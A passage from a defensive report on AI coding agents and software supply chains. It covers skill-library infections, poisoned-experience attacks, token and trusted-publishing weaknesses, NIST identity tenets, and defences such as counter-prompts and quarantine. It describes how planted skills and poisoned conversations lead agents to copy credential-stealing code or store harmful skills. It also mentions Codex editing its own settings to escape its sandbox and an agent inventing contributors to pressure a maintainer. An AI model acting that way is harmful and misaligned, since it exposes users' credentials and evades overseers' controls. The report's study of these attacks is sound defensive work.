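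The ranking of the models is also unreliable, so it would be little help to a team choosing a model for its release agent. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, DeepSeek's rate fell to 24.6% while MiniMax's rose to 30.7%. When the first round of a later experiment repeated the main set-up, DeepSeek copied 45% of the planted skills it saw and Devstral copied 52%. The six models include OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma 4, which are openly available, but none of the leading commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

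### After the planted skills are gone

To test whether an infection could sustain itself, Wu and colleagues let the library change over several rounds. In each round, the agent worked through all 153 tasks, and a program then replaced a random half of the skills that had not been planted with ones the agent had just written. After the first round, they removed all eight planted skills and ran five more rounds, so any further infection had to come from the agent's own copies.

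| Model | Infection rate after five more rounds, compared with the start | Average growth factor per round | Growth factor predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.97 times | 1.15 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.19 times | 1.04 | 4.4 |
| Devstral | 0.92 times | 0.98 | 6.6 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.50 times | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| MiniMax | 0.03 times | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.02 times | 0.46 | 5.5 |

Qwen3's infection rate rose from 34.6% to 68% with no planted skill left in the library. The study counts three of the six models as still infected: Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Devstral. Only Qwen3 shows clear growth. Gemma 4 went from about 38 infected tasks to 45, a difference that chance could explain, and Devstral's rate fell slightly. GPT-OSS still had half its starting rate, so a stricter or looser definition of "infected" could change the count. The rate for DeepSeek, which had copied most in the main test, fell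 almost to zero.

A simple calculation explains how a frequent copier can lose an infection. Let q be the number of times per round that the agent retrieves a given infected skill, c the chance that it copies the skill when it does, and φ the share of newly written skills that enter the next library. Each infected skill then leads on average to

ρ = q × c × φ

infected skills in the next round. This is the reproduction number from the package worms, with skills in place of credentials, so the infection tends to grow only if ρ is above 1.

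How the library is run largely determines φ. The other two conditions depend on the agent, which must copy infected skills often enough and keep retrieving the copies. If it copies half the time and every new skill enters the library, each infected skill needs more than two retrievals per round for the infection to grow. If the agent never retrieves a copy, ρ is zero no matter how likely it is to copy one.

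DeepSeek failed the second condition. In the five rounds after the removal, the agent retrieved no infected skills in 765 tasks. The same happened with MiniMax. Both models wrote skills closely tied to one task, whereas Qwen3 and Gemma 4 wrote general helpers that matched many unrelated tasks. For the date library, a helper that runs any test file would be a better carrier than one that checks how the library handles February 1900. Qwen3 also copied its own infected skills more often (63% of cases) than the planted ones (44%).

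The formula includes the right factors, but it did not usefully predict which infections would last. The researchers estimated q by adding each infected skill on its own to the original library and counting how many tasks retrieved it. The resulting ρ was above 1 for all six models, so the formula predicted growth in all of them. The size of the predicted growth matters less, because an infection rate that starts at 35% cannot grow sevenfold. A more serious problem is that DeepSeek had the third-highest prediction but the steepest decline.

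DeepSeek's infected skills had each matched about 12 tasks in the original library, and the agent met the same tasks again in every round, yet it never retrieved one of these skills. Wu and colleagues suggest that other skills in the changed library, perhaps DeepSeek's own harmless ones, outranked the infected ones and kept them out of the top five. They leave testing this to future work, so a team can't yet assume that an agent that writes narrow skills is safe.

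The library also changed unusually fast. After five rounds of replacing half its contents, only about seven of the original 232 harmless skills would remain, and nearly everything else would be the agent's own unreviewed work. A company that adds a few skills a month to a large collection would see much slower change. In a separate test on DeepSeek, in which the planted skills stayed in the library, the infection rate climbed to about 53% when half the library changed each round, but did not rise above its starting level when only a quarter did.

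### Poisoned experience instead of planted code

An attacker who cannot add a skill to an agent's library may still be able to influence the material the agent makes skills from. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SkillX and Anything2Skill, two research systems that turn records of past work into reusable skills. The researchers wrote 65 records that made a harmful action, such as sending data to an outsider, look like a routine part of the job, so that the system would write the harmful skill itself.

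Turning harmful records into skills made the harm harder to detect. A language model acting as a judge flagged 98.5% of the records but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX made from them. SkillX made 264 skills from 65 records, or about four per record, so these percentages overstate the effect if some of the skills left out the harmful step. Anything2Skill is a fairer comparison because it usually made just one skill from each record it accepted. In that test, the judge flagged all of the records but only 44% of the skills.

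The SkillX system also kept selecting harmful skills after Ying and colleagues deleted the original records. They gave it 25 tasks that invited a harmful skill, and it selected such a skill in ten tasks before the deletion and eight afterward. They report this as 80% persistence, but with only ten cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. SkillX stores its skills separately from the records, so deleting the records could not have removed the skills, and the drop from ten to eight may be chance.

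No harmful action ran against a live service in these tests. A task counted as a success for the attacker if the system selected a skill that the detectors flagged as harmful, so the count left out harmful skills they missed. The library also had a far larger share of skills from poisoned records than a typical one. In the SkillX test that produced a 56.2% success rate, 305 of the 356 skills came from such records. All the results come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

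*EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can feed whole conversations to an agent that learns from them. Each of the 800 test conversations contained a harmful request, an invented reply that fulfilled it, and a final message praising the reply and asking the agent to save this behaviour for future use. The requests covered subjects including cybercrime, privacy violations and physical harm. AutoSkill, an agent that generates its own skills, stored a usable harmful skill from 18.8% of the conversations at the first attempt and 51.6% within four attempts.

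The stored skills affected later answers. When the researchers asked AutoSkill questions with any obvious harmful intent removed, 19.2% of its answers were harmful after the attack, compared with 6.5% for a clean agent. For Voyager, another agent with a skill library, the share rose from 5.5% to 32.5%. A third agent, ExpeL, also gave more harmful answers, but it refused 51% of the questions, up from 16%, so an attack can also make an agent less useful.

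These rates were measured under conditions that favoured the attacker. Kim and colleagues wrote the later questions to resemble the stored skills, which made retrieval likely. The main agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, which also served as the attacker and the judge. The attack makes most sense against a shared assistant that learns from all its users, because a user who attacked a private agent would corrupt only their own. In a software company, the shared assistant might be a support agent that learns from customers' messages and passes its skills to the agents that write code.

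Lin and colleagues tested 40 payloads on two open-source agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw has self-evolution as an add-on, while Hermes was designed around it. The payloads targeted confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy. All 40 persisted in Hermes, despite its security scanner. The 95% confidence interval for that rate starts at about 91%, but it does not apply to attacks in general because the researchers chose the payloads. Persistence is an earlier step than the copying that Wu and colleagues measured, because an agent can keep harmful material in its store without ever copying it into anything new.

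In all four studies, harmful material from outside became part of what an agent stored and could use later. Only EVOMAL tested whether an agent's infected skills went on to produce more infected skills, and only one of its six models showed clear growth. The evidence that harmful material persists is therefore much broader than the evidence that it keeps spreading on its own.

### Spread outside the laboratory

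None of the four studies reports an agent's skill library infecting itself outside a laboratory, and none of the incidents described earlier involved this. Some parts of such an attack already exist. Attackers have published hundreds of malicious skills, and in Forever Security's tests a planted file led Codex to make a lasting change to its own settings. In the reported attacks, though, the agent ran the attacker's code or followed the attacker's instructions, but did not write the code into a new skill and later copy that skill again.

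The word "worm" also has a narrower meaning in EVOMAL than in ChainDrop. The infection spread between skills in one agent's library but never reached a second agent. It could spread further only if agents shared a library or published the skills they write. Other experimental attacks have spread between agents. Lin and colleagues cite ClawWorm, which did so in 64.5% of 1,800 trials.

Such infections are probably rare for now, because few companies let an agent write executable skills from examples that strangers can supply and then reuse those skills without review. But the lack of reports is weak evidence that none has occurred. The audits of malicious skills covered public registries, and outsiders cannot scan a company's private library. A company that found code that steals credentials in one of its agent's skills would also have trouble tracing it, since the example the agent copied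 might no longer exist.

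## Safeguards for credentials and releases

Harmful code reaches a program's users only through a release, whether it came from a worm, a planted file or an agent's own skill. Several safeguards, most of them older than AI agents, therefore limit who can publish, from where and for how long. Attackers have tested some over the past year, but the argument for others is still based mainly on their design.

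### A 90-day key and a ten-minute token

Suppose the maintainer of the date library installs a poisoned package as soon as it appears, and the malware immediately copies her publishing credential. Researchers find the package 11 minutes later, as they did with Tensorlake. The thief can still use the credential until it expires or she revokes it.

| When she revokes it | Thief's time with a 90-day key | Thief's time with a ten-minute token |
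|---|---|---|
| As soon as researchers find the package | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |
| A day after they find it | 24 hours 11 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Never | 90 days | 10 minutes |

If a credential's owner reacts to a theft at once, using a short-lived token instead of a 90-day key cuts the thief's access by one minute. The token helps far more when the owner learns of the theft late or never, which is common. Most of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. If the owner never revokes the stolen credential, the thief can use the 90-day key for almost 13,000 times as long as the token.

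The table describes the earliest victim and assumes that both credentials were new when the malware copied them. A later victim who installs the package in the tenth minute could lose a token that keeps working for nine minutes after the discovery.

Ten minutes is still long enough for a worm to spread, since ChainDrop may have taken only about three minutes to get from its first package to an unrelated publisher.

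The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect standard, wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes. In its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), members report production systems that store tokens for agents that last four months. The foundation also wants organisations to treat API keys as deprecated. But in March 2026 most model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required a key for direct access, so a company that wanted to keep keys away from its agents had to put a gateway between them and the provider.

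### Tokens that work only for their holder

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A protocol called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties the token to a cryptographic key. The program requesting access creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The server that issues the token puts a fingerprint of the public key in it. For each request, the program signs a short statement containing the address, the type of request and the time. The receiving server checks the signature against the fingerprint, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it.

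NIST expects such protocols to mitigate many cases of token theft. DPoP, for example, would stop other copies of ChainDrop from using the stolen tokens it leaves in public commit messages, unless the malware had also copied the private key. The OpenID Foundation recommends keeping credentials in protected hardware, which makes copying much harder, although malware on the machine might still use the hardware to sign requests. The worms stole tokens that were not bound to a private key, so their success is not evidence of how well DPoP would work.

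SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, lets a program get its first credential without a stored password. A service on the machine, usually SPIRE, checks details of the requesting program, such as its user account or container, against a list that an administrator has approved. If they match, the service issues a short-lived certificate or token containing the program's name, such as `spiffe://example.org/release-agent`. A worm that searches the settings files finds no password there, and malware on another machine cannot pass the check, but malware inside the approved program can still obtain a credential.

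The release agent that saved a risky download script would also pass, because it still ran under the same account. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, proposes a stricter identity in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). An agent would present claims about its current state, which could include its code hash, model version, tools and skills. For riskier work, a separate service would compare the code the agent had loaded with a signed list. If the list covered skills, this check could detect the new script, but it would require as many approvals as hashing the skills folder.

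### Malicious code inside the build

A short-lived token offers much less protection when malicious code runs inside a job that can request new ones. When one token expires, the code asks for another. If it runs for J minutes and each token lasts ten, the thief can have access for up to

J + 10 minutes

because the code can request a last token just before the job ends. GitHub's own machines stop a job after six hours, which makes the maximum six hours and ten minutes, or 37 times the life of one token. A company's permanent server has no such cut-off, so access lasts until somebody removes the malware. The malicious versions of agent-framework tried to obtain tokens in this way, though nobody has confirmed that they succeeded.

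Zero Hunt's *IronWorm npm*, a blog post that relays research by JFrog, describes an npm worm from June 2026 that published copies of itself through trusted publishing's token exchange.

Maintainers can reduce this risk by building and publishing a package in separate jobs. On GitHub, a workflow can allow only one job to request identity tokens. The first job, which lacks this permission, installs the dependencies, runs the tests and builds the package. The second job has the permission and publishes the finished file, but runs no outside code. Malware in a dependency could then no longer request a publishing token. It could still alter the file before the second job receives it, so maintainers would need to inspect the file before releasing it. Staged publishing gives them a chance to do this by holding the new version until they approve it.

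### How an abandoned name gave a right to publish

Trusted publishing is meant to stop people who do not control a project's repository from publishing its releases. In 2026, researchers at Bloom Security found that npm enforced this too loosely because it bound each package to the name of a repository, and on GitHub a name can pass to a different owner.

GitHub identifies a repository by name (the owner's name and the project's) and by permanent numbers for the owner and the repository, which stay the same after a rename or transfer. GitHub's identity tokens contain both the name and the numbers, but according to Help Net Security, npm did not check the numbers.

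Suppose the maintainer registered the repository `date-dev/dates` and the workflow `publish.yml`, and later renamed her GitHub account. This made the name `date-dev` available, so a stranger could register it, create a repository called `dates` and add a workflow called `publish.yml`.

| Contents of the identity token | Maintainer, before the rename | Stranger | Did npm check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
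| Repository name | `date-dev/dates` | `date-dev/dates` | Yes |
| Workflow file | `publish.yml` | `publish.yml` | Yes |
| Owner's permanent number | 1001 | 2002 | No |
| Repository's permanent number | 501 | 902 | No |

The stranger matched on everything npm checked, so he could get a credential from npm to publish the date library without stealing anyone's password or token.

After the rename, the maintainer's own next release would presumably have failed because her token carried a different name, prompting her to correct the registration. The exposed packages were therefore probably ones that nobody had released recently.

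Bloom counted more than 1,500 of them, with over a million downloads a month in total, or an average of roughly 670 each. When somebody renames or deletes an account, GitHub retires the name of any repository that had more than 100 clones (copies made with Git) in the previous week. Bloom says it left these already protected projects out of its count.

Bloom showed that the attack works by carrying it out in full on a package and repositories it controlled. Bloom's Golan Myers says it is unknown whether anyone has used it against a real victim. Bloom reports in a contributed article, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026), that it blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the affected packages. This shows that agents try to install such packages, but not that anyone had hijacked that one.

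Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub validated it three days later. Bloom says it received no reply after 8 July, despite six follow-ups. GitHub announced a new rule on 2 October. A registration now expires after 48 hours if it has not been used to publish anything. The first successful release binds the registration to the repository's permanent ID, so anyone who later takes over the name will have a different ID.

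GitHub did not say in its statement whether it also bound registrations that had published before the change. Bloom says that npm's trusted publishing for GitLab, a rival to GitHub, has the same weakness. Bloom has not published the names of the exposed packages, so users cannot look them up. Maintainers can list their own registrations with `npm trust list` and replace any that point to a renamed or transferred repository.

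### What a valid attestation proves

The stranger's release would have carried a valid provenance attestation, because GitHub had issued his identity token. The attestation would have correctly named `date-dev/dates` as the repository where the build ran. Users can verify from a signature which repository built a package, but not whether that repository still belongs to the people they trust.

Help Net Security suggests checking that the attestation names the project's expected repository. This would expose the stranger only if the user knew that the maintainer had moved, because the new release and last year's would show the same name. The permanent numbers would differ, and Sigstore's certificates for GitHub builds include them, so a program could detect a switch that a person would probably miss.

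Attackers exploited a similar gap on 1 June 2026, when they published the Miasma worm in more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages. They had taken over a maintainer's account and used it to add a fake release workflow to temporary branches (separate lines of work in a repository). They did not need to change the protected main branch because npm trusted a workflow with the right filename on any branch, as Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*. The attestations were valid and correctly recorded the temporary branches, but nobody checked them.

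In both cases GitHub had already supplied the information needed to refuse the release. The permanent number would have revealed the stranger, and the branch name would have revealed the counterfeit workflow. Maintainers can close much of the gap that Red Hat's attackers used if they register a GitHub deployment environment along with the workflow and allow only the main branch to use it. But an attacker who takes over an administrator's account may be able to change that setting.

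Maintainers' accounts are an obvious target for this reason. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by an npm maintainer, describes a campaign in which strangers with a polished manner pressed the developers of some of the most widely used Node.js packages to install "review software" from a direct download link.

Provenance is more useful against a thief who has a publishing token but no access to the repository. The thief can upload a package from his own computer but cannot produce an attestation that the project's workflow built it. In the durabletask attack, one sign pointing to a stolen token was the lack of any matching workflow run. A missing attestation prevents harm only if somebody notices it before installing the package.

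According to Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026), PyPI project pages now show a warning if a project stops providing attestations, if only some files in a release have them, or if a release comes from a different repository or workflow than before. Since July 2026, PyPI has also refused new files for any release more than 14 days old, which stops an attacker from adding a malicious file to an old version that people already trust.

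Some warnings will be false alarms, because organisations rename themselves and move their code. Older projects also often publish releases without attestations. The larger limitation may be that the warnings appear on a web page, which a coding agent or build pipeline does not need to open when it installs packages from the command line.

### When agent A delegates to B and then C

Even a short-lived credential that is properly bound to its holder may not show the registry on whose behalf the holder is acting. Suppose the maintainer asks coding agent A to fix the leap-year bug and release the result. A passes the release to agent B, which asks agent C to upload the package. If each agent passes on the maintainer's token, every log will show her as the person who acted.

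OAuth, the most common standard for giving a program limited access to an account, has an extension called token exchange for when agents pass work to one another. Each agent that receives a token exchanges it at an authorisation server for a new one. The new token identifies the subject (whoever the work is being done for) and the actor (the agent doing it), and can carry fewer permissions than the old one.

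| Who uses the token | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Maintainer | A | None | Edit and publish the date library |
| Agent B | Maintainer | B | A | Publish the date library |
| Agent C | Maintainer | C | B, A | Upload version 1.2.4 |

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that permissions shrink at each step. It also recommends that organisations limit the length of chains they control and cancel every later token when somebody revokes an earlier one. If an attacker took control of C, these rules would stop the attacker from using the maintainer's authority to publish her other packages, but not from uploading a poisoned version 1.2.4.

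In practice the chain often breaks. The OpenID Foundation warns that existing token formats "do not cleanly represent" where such a request came from, and that the last service may see only the last agent. The token exchange standard, RFC 8693, is part of the reason. It allows a token to list earlier actors, but only as information. The receiving server must base its decision on the current actor and the token's main contents. The registry could therefore record that A was involved, but the standard gives it no way to refuse the upload because of something A did.

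Token exchange also makes revocation harder. If every exchange produces a fresh ten-minute token, and A and B each wait until just before their tokens expire to exchange them, C could hold a working token almost 30 minutes after A received the first one, even if the maintainer had changed her mind in the meantime. An authorisation server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it replaces.

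Chains that cross company boundaries are harder still, because each company has to decide whose tokens to accept. The OpenID Foundation reports that many deployments rely on manually maintained lists and unsigned descriptions of agents and tools. It proposes distributing signed information about trusted issuers through its own standard, OpenID Federation, but acknowledges that this would not address prompt injection.

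Several drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, cover parts of the problem. Besides the Transaction Tokens mentioned earlier, NIST points to work on workload identity across several systems (WIMSE) and a method for using one service's statement of identity to get access to another. These build on SPIFFE and OAuth.

*Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft from May, goes further and proposes that competing registrars issue identities to agents. Agents backed by security hardware would get the highest level of trust, and others could join at a lower level and build a reputation. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so submission does not imply the organisation's support. A registered identity would help the package registry identify agent C, but it would not show whether the maintainer had asked for a release.

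### NIST's ten design tenets

NIST began its project on agent identity with a February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues. They planned to build on OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, as well as standards for creating and removing accounts across systems and setting detailed access rules. One proposed use was in software build and deployment pipelines. The initial project excluded outside agents from untrusted sources, which are a particular problem for open-source maintainers. It would not cover the AI agent that invented contributors to pressure a maintainer during AISI's tests.

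The paper drew more than 600 responses, which NIST used to write the ten principles in Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published on 27 October. The project's title now refers to "SI" agents instead of AI agents. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies are to use in place of "artificial intelligence" under a September executive order. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the order applies to official communications and non-statutory documents. In NIST's publications, the term therefore covers ordinary coding assistants and does not imply superhuman abilities.

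Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets as connected requirements. They would apply to the date library's release agent roughly as follows.

| What the tenets require | What this could mean for the release agent |
|---|---|
| An accountable identity, separate from the people and systems the agent works for | It publishes under its own name, not the maintainer's |
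| A link to whoever launched the agent | An investigator can trace a release to the person who started the agent |
| Minimal, temporary and revocable access | It can publish one library, for a few minutes, and the maintainer can withdraw the right |
| Human involvement when the stakes rise | She approves each release, but not each test run |
| Separation between what the agent may do and what it decides to try | A program outside the model enforces the limits |
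| A tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter | It cannot delete its own mistakes from the log |

Separating permission from decision matters most for prompt injection. If a stranger's bug report leads the model to try to publish a different package, an ordinary program with fixed rules should block the release. Security engineers call this a deterministic access decision because the same request always gets the same answer, whereas a model's answer may vary. NIST argues that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and that stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, minimal access, separate policy and deterministic decisions.

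The agent with the risky download script could meet most of these requirements and keep a perfect log. Human approval offers the best chance of catching the problem, but only if the maintainer examines the package as well as the request to publish it.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and the project's purpose is to close that gap. NIST plans demonstrations with commercially available products, followed by a practice guide. According to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, NIST outlined one such demonstration in a software development setting in September. Until NIST or someone else publishes results, the tenets are well informed but untested.

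### Whether agents need new standards

NIST considers existing identity standards the right foundation but expects that they will have to evolve. The Coalition for Secure AI also wants to extend current systems, not replace them. Many organisations seem to agree. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviews responses to a separate NIST request. The most frequent demands include agent identities with narrow credentials, least privilege, and an agent-specific "profile or overlay" to supplement existing guidance.

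NIST's August post drew critical comments. One commenter, from Hushmesh, a company working on its own approach, argued that an agent depends on the operators, keys and infrastructure of whoever runs it, and that these dependencies accumulate when agents from different organisations work together. The commenter said agents need a new architecture that makes these dependencies verifiable. Several commenters were promoting their own products or papers, so the number of objections is a poor measure of how many experts share them.

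The OpenID Foundation concedes that two agents built on the same model can behave in fundamentally different ways in different contexts, and that current systems have no standard way to represent this. This problem is very close to identity drift, because a service that receives an agent's token has no agreed way to find out what the agent has learned. The foundation's concession carries more weight because it maintains one of the existing standards and has reason to defend them.

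For publishing credentials, the evidence mostly favours the existing standards. The Red Hat attack and the npm flaw were both possible because npm ignored information already in a standard token. A company that still gives its agents four-month tokens can also shorten their lifetime now. Inside one company, where all the agents can use the same authorisation server, token exchange can already track A, B and C reasonably well.

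New standards look more necessary when a chain crosses several companies, or when an agent's permissions should depend on what it has learned. Even good standards would leave a harder problem, which another of NIST's commenters raised: permissions limit what an agent can reach, but not what it does with that access. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft made the related point in their filings that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that was authorised to act and caused harm anyway.

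## Safeguards for agents that rewrite their own skills and instructions

Short-lived tokens and registry rules control how an agent gets the right to publish, but not what it learns before it publishes. Controlling what it learns requires checking its skills, notes and settings, which keep changing after someone approves the agent. Researchers have measured how well some detectors and cautionary prompts do this, but the evidence for stricter measures, such as quarantine and rollback, comes mostly from proofs, checklists and experience with ordinary software.

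### What a check at installation leaves out

Suppose the maintainer of the date library installs a coding agent with 20 skills, and a scanner checks all of them. Four weeks later, the agent has written 120 more. A scanner that runs only at installation does not check the new skills. If it missed harmful code in one of the original 20, the agent may have copied that code into several of the new ones.

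Wu and colleagues state the problem as a theorem about defences that examine only what outsiders submit and which submitted skills the agent calls by name. Once the agent has read a planted skill as an example, such a defence makes no difference to the chance of copying:

P(copy | example read, defence on) = P(copy | example read, defence off)

The result follows almost directly from the definitions, since these defences do nothing after the agent has read the example. It still shows that a better defence must act on what the agent reads or what it saves.

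Lists of components go out of date for a similar reason. Many companies keep a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that they usually generate when they build it. When somebody finds a flaw in a component, they search these lists for affected programs. A skill that the agent writes after the build is not on the list, and generating a new list may not help much, because code copied into a skill has no package name or version to search for. Downloaded skills are hard to track too. According to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), developers publish them without the lockfiles, update bots and automated checks that keep known-vulnerable versions out of mature package registries.

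### Detectors tested on planted and copied skills

Wu and colleagues ran four kinds of detector on their eight planted skills and on the infected skills that agents wrote after reading them.

| Detector | Planted skills caught | Harmless library skills flagged | Infected copies caught | Harmless new skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of known bad names | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Code scanner | 100% | 8% | 85% | 19% |
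| Code scanner, after a one-line change to the harmful code | 25% | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Safety classifier | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Prompt-injection classifier | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |

Even a list of every planted skill's name flagged none of the 275 infected copies, because the agents had chosen new names. (The 0% detection rate for the planted skills themselves is odd, and presumably describes a list made before anyone knew about them.) The injection classifier caught all eight planted skills, but also flagged about 109 of the 232 harmless ones. Among newly written skills, it flagged harmless ones about four times as often as infected ones. The code scanner did best, but only because it detected one feature of the test code that an attacker could easily change.

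The researchers also tried a filter that rejected new skills resembling the planted code when the agent tried to save them. It kept every infected skill out of the library, but the harmful code still contacted the attacker's server in 49 of 153 tasks because the agent ran each new tool before saving it. Checking skills when they are saved therefore protects later tasks, but not the credentials the agent can reach during the current one.

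Lin and colleagues found a simpler gap in the Hermes framework, which scans skills that users install but by default does not scan skills that the agent writes. All 40 test payloads got through this second route, called the learning route. When the researchers sent the same payloads through the installation route, the scanner blocked one. It flagged three others in one of three runs, but those attacks still succeeded. The paper's abstract attributes the single block to the learning route, and its conclusion gives the figure as five out of eight, but the detailed results support one in 40 on the installation route.

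The payloads included attempts to fill up memory and to build a profile of the user's moods, which a security scanner may not look for, so this is not a detection rate for ordinary malware. OpenClaw, the other framework in the study, held all 40 in a queue for the user to approve. Lin and colleagues count this as blocking every attack, but they did not test what users would do with the queue.

### Telling the agent to be careful

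The most effective defence Wu and colleagues measured was a short addition to the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. This "counter-prompt" warns the agent that comments in retrieved code may present parts of the code as mandatory, and tells it not to copy those parts unless the task needs them.

In the main tests, the counter-prompt cut the infection rate from 20–42% to at most 1.8%, and no harmful code contacted the server. The highest rate in any test was 6.7% (one infection in 15 tasks), with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 30% because there were so few tasks. The defence also worked when the researchers rewrote the planted skills to get past it, but they leave open whether it would stop an attacker who had its exact text.

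The counter-prompt did not significantly reduce task completion, but a task counted as complete if the agent submitted any solution within 15 steps, whether or not it was correct. The counter-prompt also made agents copy harmless code less often. DeepSeek did so in 2% of tasks, down from 13.7%, which could matter for an agent that is supposed to learn from examples.

Shao and colleagues tried mitigations for each of the four kinds of self-change, with weaker results. When the model had trained itself, they gave it some extra safety training afterward. For the other three kinds, they added a sentence or two to the prompt, for example telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules.

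| What they tried to protect | Measure | Before learning | No mitigation | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Model weights | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Tools | Malicious outside projects refused | Not applicable | 7.3% | 69% |

The prompts for memory and workflow restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. The tool prompt, an instruction to assess a project's safety before using it, helped far more, but the model still accepted 31% of the malicious projects. That test used only malicious projects, so it does not show how many harmless ones the model would refuse. Shao and colleagues propose scanning every new tool and having a second model check it before reuse, but they did not test either step.

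The difference between the two studies may come from how specific the instructions were. When Wu and colleagues replaced the counter-prompt with a general warning to be careful, DeepSeek's infection rate was about 31%, not far below the 42% with no defence. But operators can write specific instructions only for tricks that are already known.

### Quarantine and signatures

Quarantine does not depend on the model's cooperation. When the date library's agent writes a new skill, the skill goes into a folder that the agent's search program cannot use. A curator, either a person or a separate service, examines it there. If it passes, the curator signs the whole skill with a key the agent cannot reach, records it in a log and moves it to the searchable library. The search program checks both the signature and the log before offering a skill as an example.

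In the earlier formula for infections inside a library, ρ = q × c × φ, the counter-prompt reduces c, the chance of copying, and quarantine reduces q, the number of times the agent retrieves an infected skill. Wu and colleagues prove that q becomes negligible for skills the agent wrote, whatever the model, but did not test this experimentally. The proof assumes that quarantined text cannot reach the agent by another route, such as an error message, and that no skill leaves quarantine during the period considered.

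An agent cannot reuse what it has learned if its skills never leave quarantine, so a practical system has to release some of them. The guarantee then depends on the curator. If the curator misses a share m of infected skills, the growth factor falls from ρ to roughly m × ρ. Qwen3's infection grew by an average factor of 1.15 per round, so catching 13% of infected skills would have stopped that growth. The formula had predicted a factor of 7.3, which would require catching 86%. The real requirement is probably between the two, because growth slowed as infected skills filled the library. Even a mediocre curator might therefore prevent an epidemic, although a single missed skill could still steal a token.

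*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) describes an automated curator that checks a new skill's format, replays tasks with and without the skill, and asks a language model to look for false claims, contradictions and unsafe advice. A later stage tests skills together, because two that work well separately can conflict. Rejected skills cannot be used to build new ones. The replay might not expose a skill that does its job but also steals credentials, so security depends heavily on the language model's review. In Ying and colleagues' tests, a language model reviewer flagged few of the skills that one system had made from harmful records.

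### Settings the agent cannot write

In Forever Security's tests, Codex edited its own settings and then ran a second copy of itself without the sandbox. An administrator can prevent this by running the agent under a separate account from the developer's and keeping its settings in a file that the agent's account can read but not write. The agent must also ignore settings from anywhere else, including the project folder. If planted text then causes the model to try to add a server to the settings file, the operating system blocks the edit. A second copy of the agent would run under the same restricted account.

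Lin and colleagues propose this principle for all critical safety rules, by analogy with hardware that stops programs from overwriting protected memory, but they have not tested it on a self-evolving agent. File permissions are old and reliable, so the harder part is finding every file that can change the agent's limits. Skills and notes need other protection because the agent must be able to write them to learn.

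### Rolling back what an agent has learned

Versioned memory keeps the old copy whenever an agent changes a note or skill, and records the session and material that led to the change. A maintainer who finds a poisoned entry can restore the version that preceded it.

Choosing which version to restore is difficult. If the agent writes 30 skills a week and a harmful example arrived three weeks ago, restoring the library from that day discards 90 skills, most of them probably good. A record of which examples the agent read for each new skill would let her remove only the suspect skills. In the main test of DeepSeek, this record would have identified 120 of the 153 tasks as suspect, 64 of which had produced infected skills. She would still have to check the skills from those 120 tasks, but not those from the other 33.

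Rollback for learning agents is still a proposal. Shao and colleagues include it in a deployment checklist, along with a log that nobody can alter and checkpoints marked as safe. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, also recommends demoting or rolling back a skill when later evidence counts against it. Lin and colleagues found that neither OpenClaw nor Hermes could roll back learned material in the versions they examined.

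Old versions also help detect slow drift, because the maintainer can compare the agent with a copy from months ago. But the archive also needs protection. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) lists version rollback as a threat to stored skills, since an attacker who can restore an old version can bring back a flaw that was later fixed.

### Permissions that lapse when the agent changes

A service could prevent identity drift by tying an agent's permission to its stored state. When the maintainer approves the release agent, the service computes a fingerprint of its instructions, memory, skills and settings, and records it with the agent's permission to publish. The service computes the fingerprint again whenever the agent requests a publishing token. If the two fingerprints differ, the agent can still edit and test code, but it cannot publish until she approves the changes.

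Like the hash of the skills folder discussed earlier, this would have flagged the risky download script but not a later change to the file the script fetches.

Linking a credential to the agent's whole state remains a proposal, similar to the signed list of approved code and skills that the Coalition for Secure AI suggests. *ClawGuard* (2026) applies part of this idea to skills. A language model inspects each skill before its first use, and the system stores the verdict. A modified skill needs another inspection. The system doesn't cover the agent's memory or its right to publish, and it relies on a model for approval.

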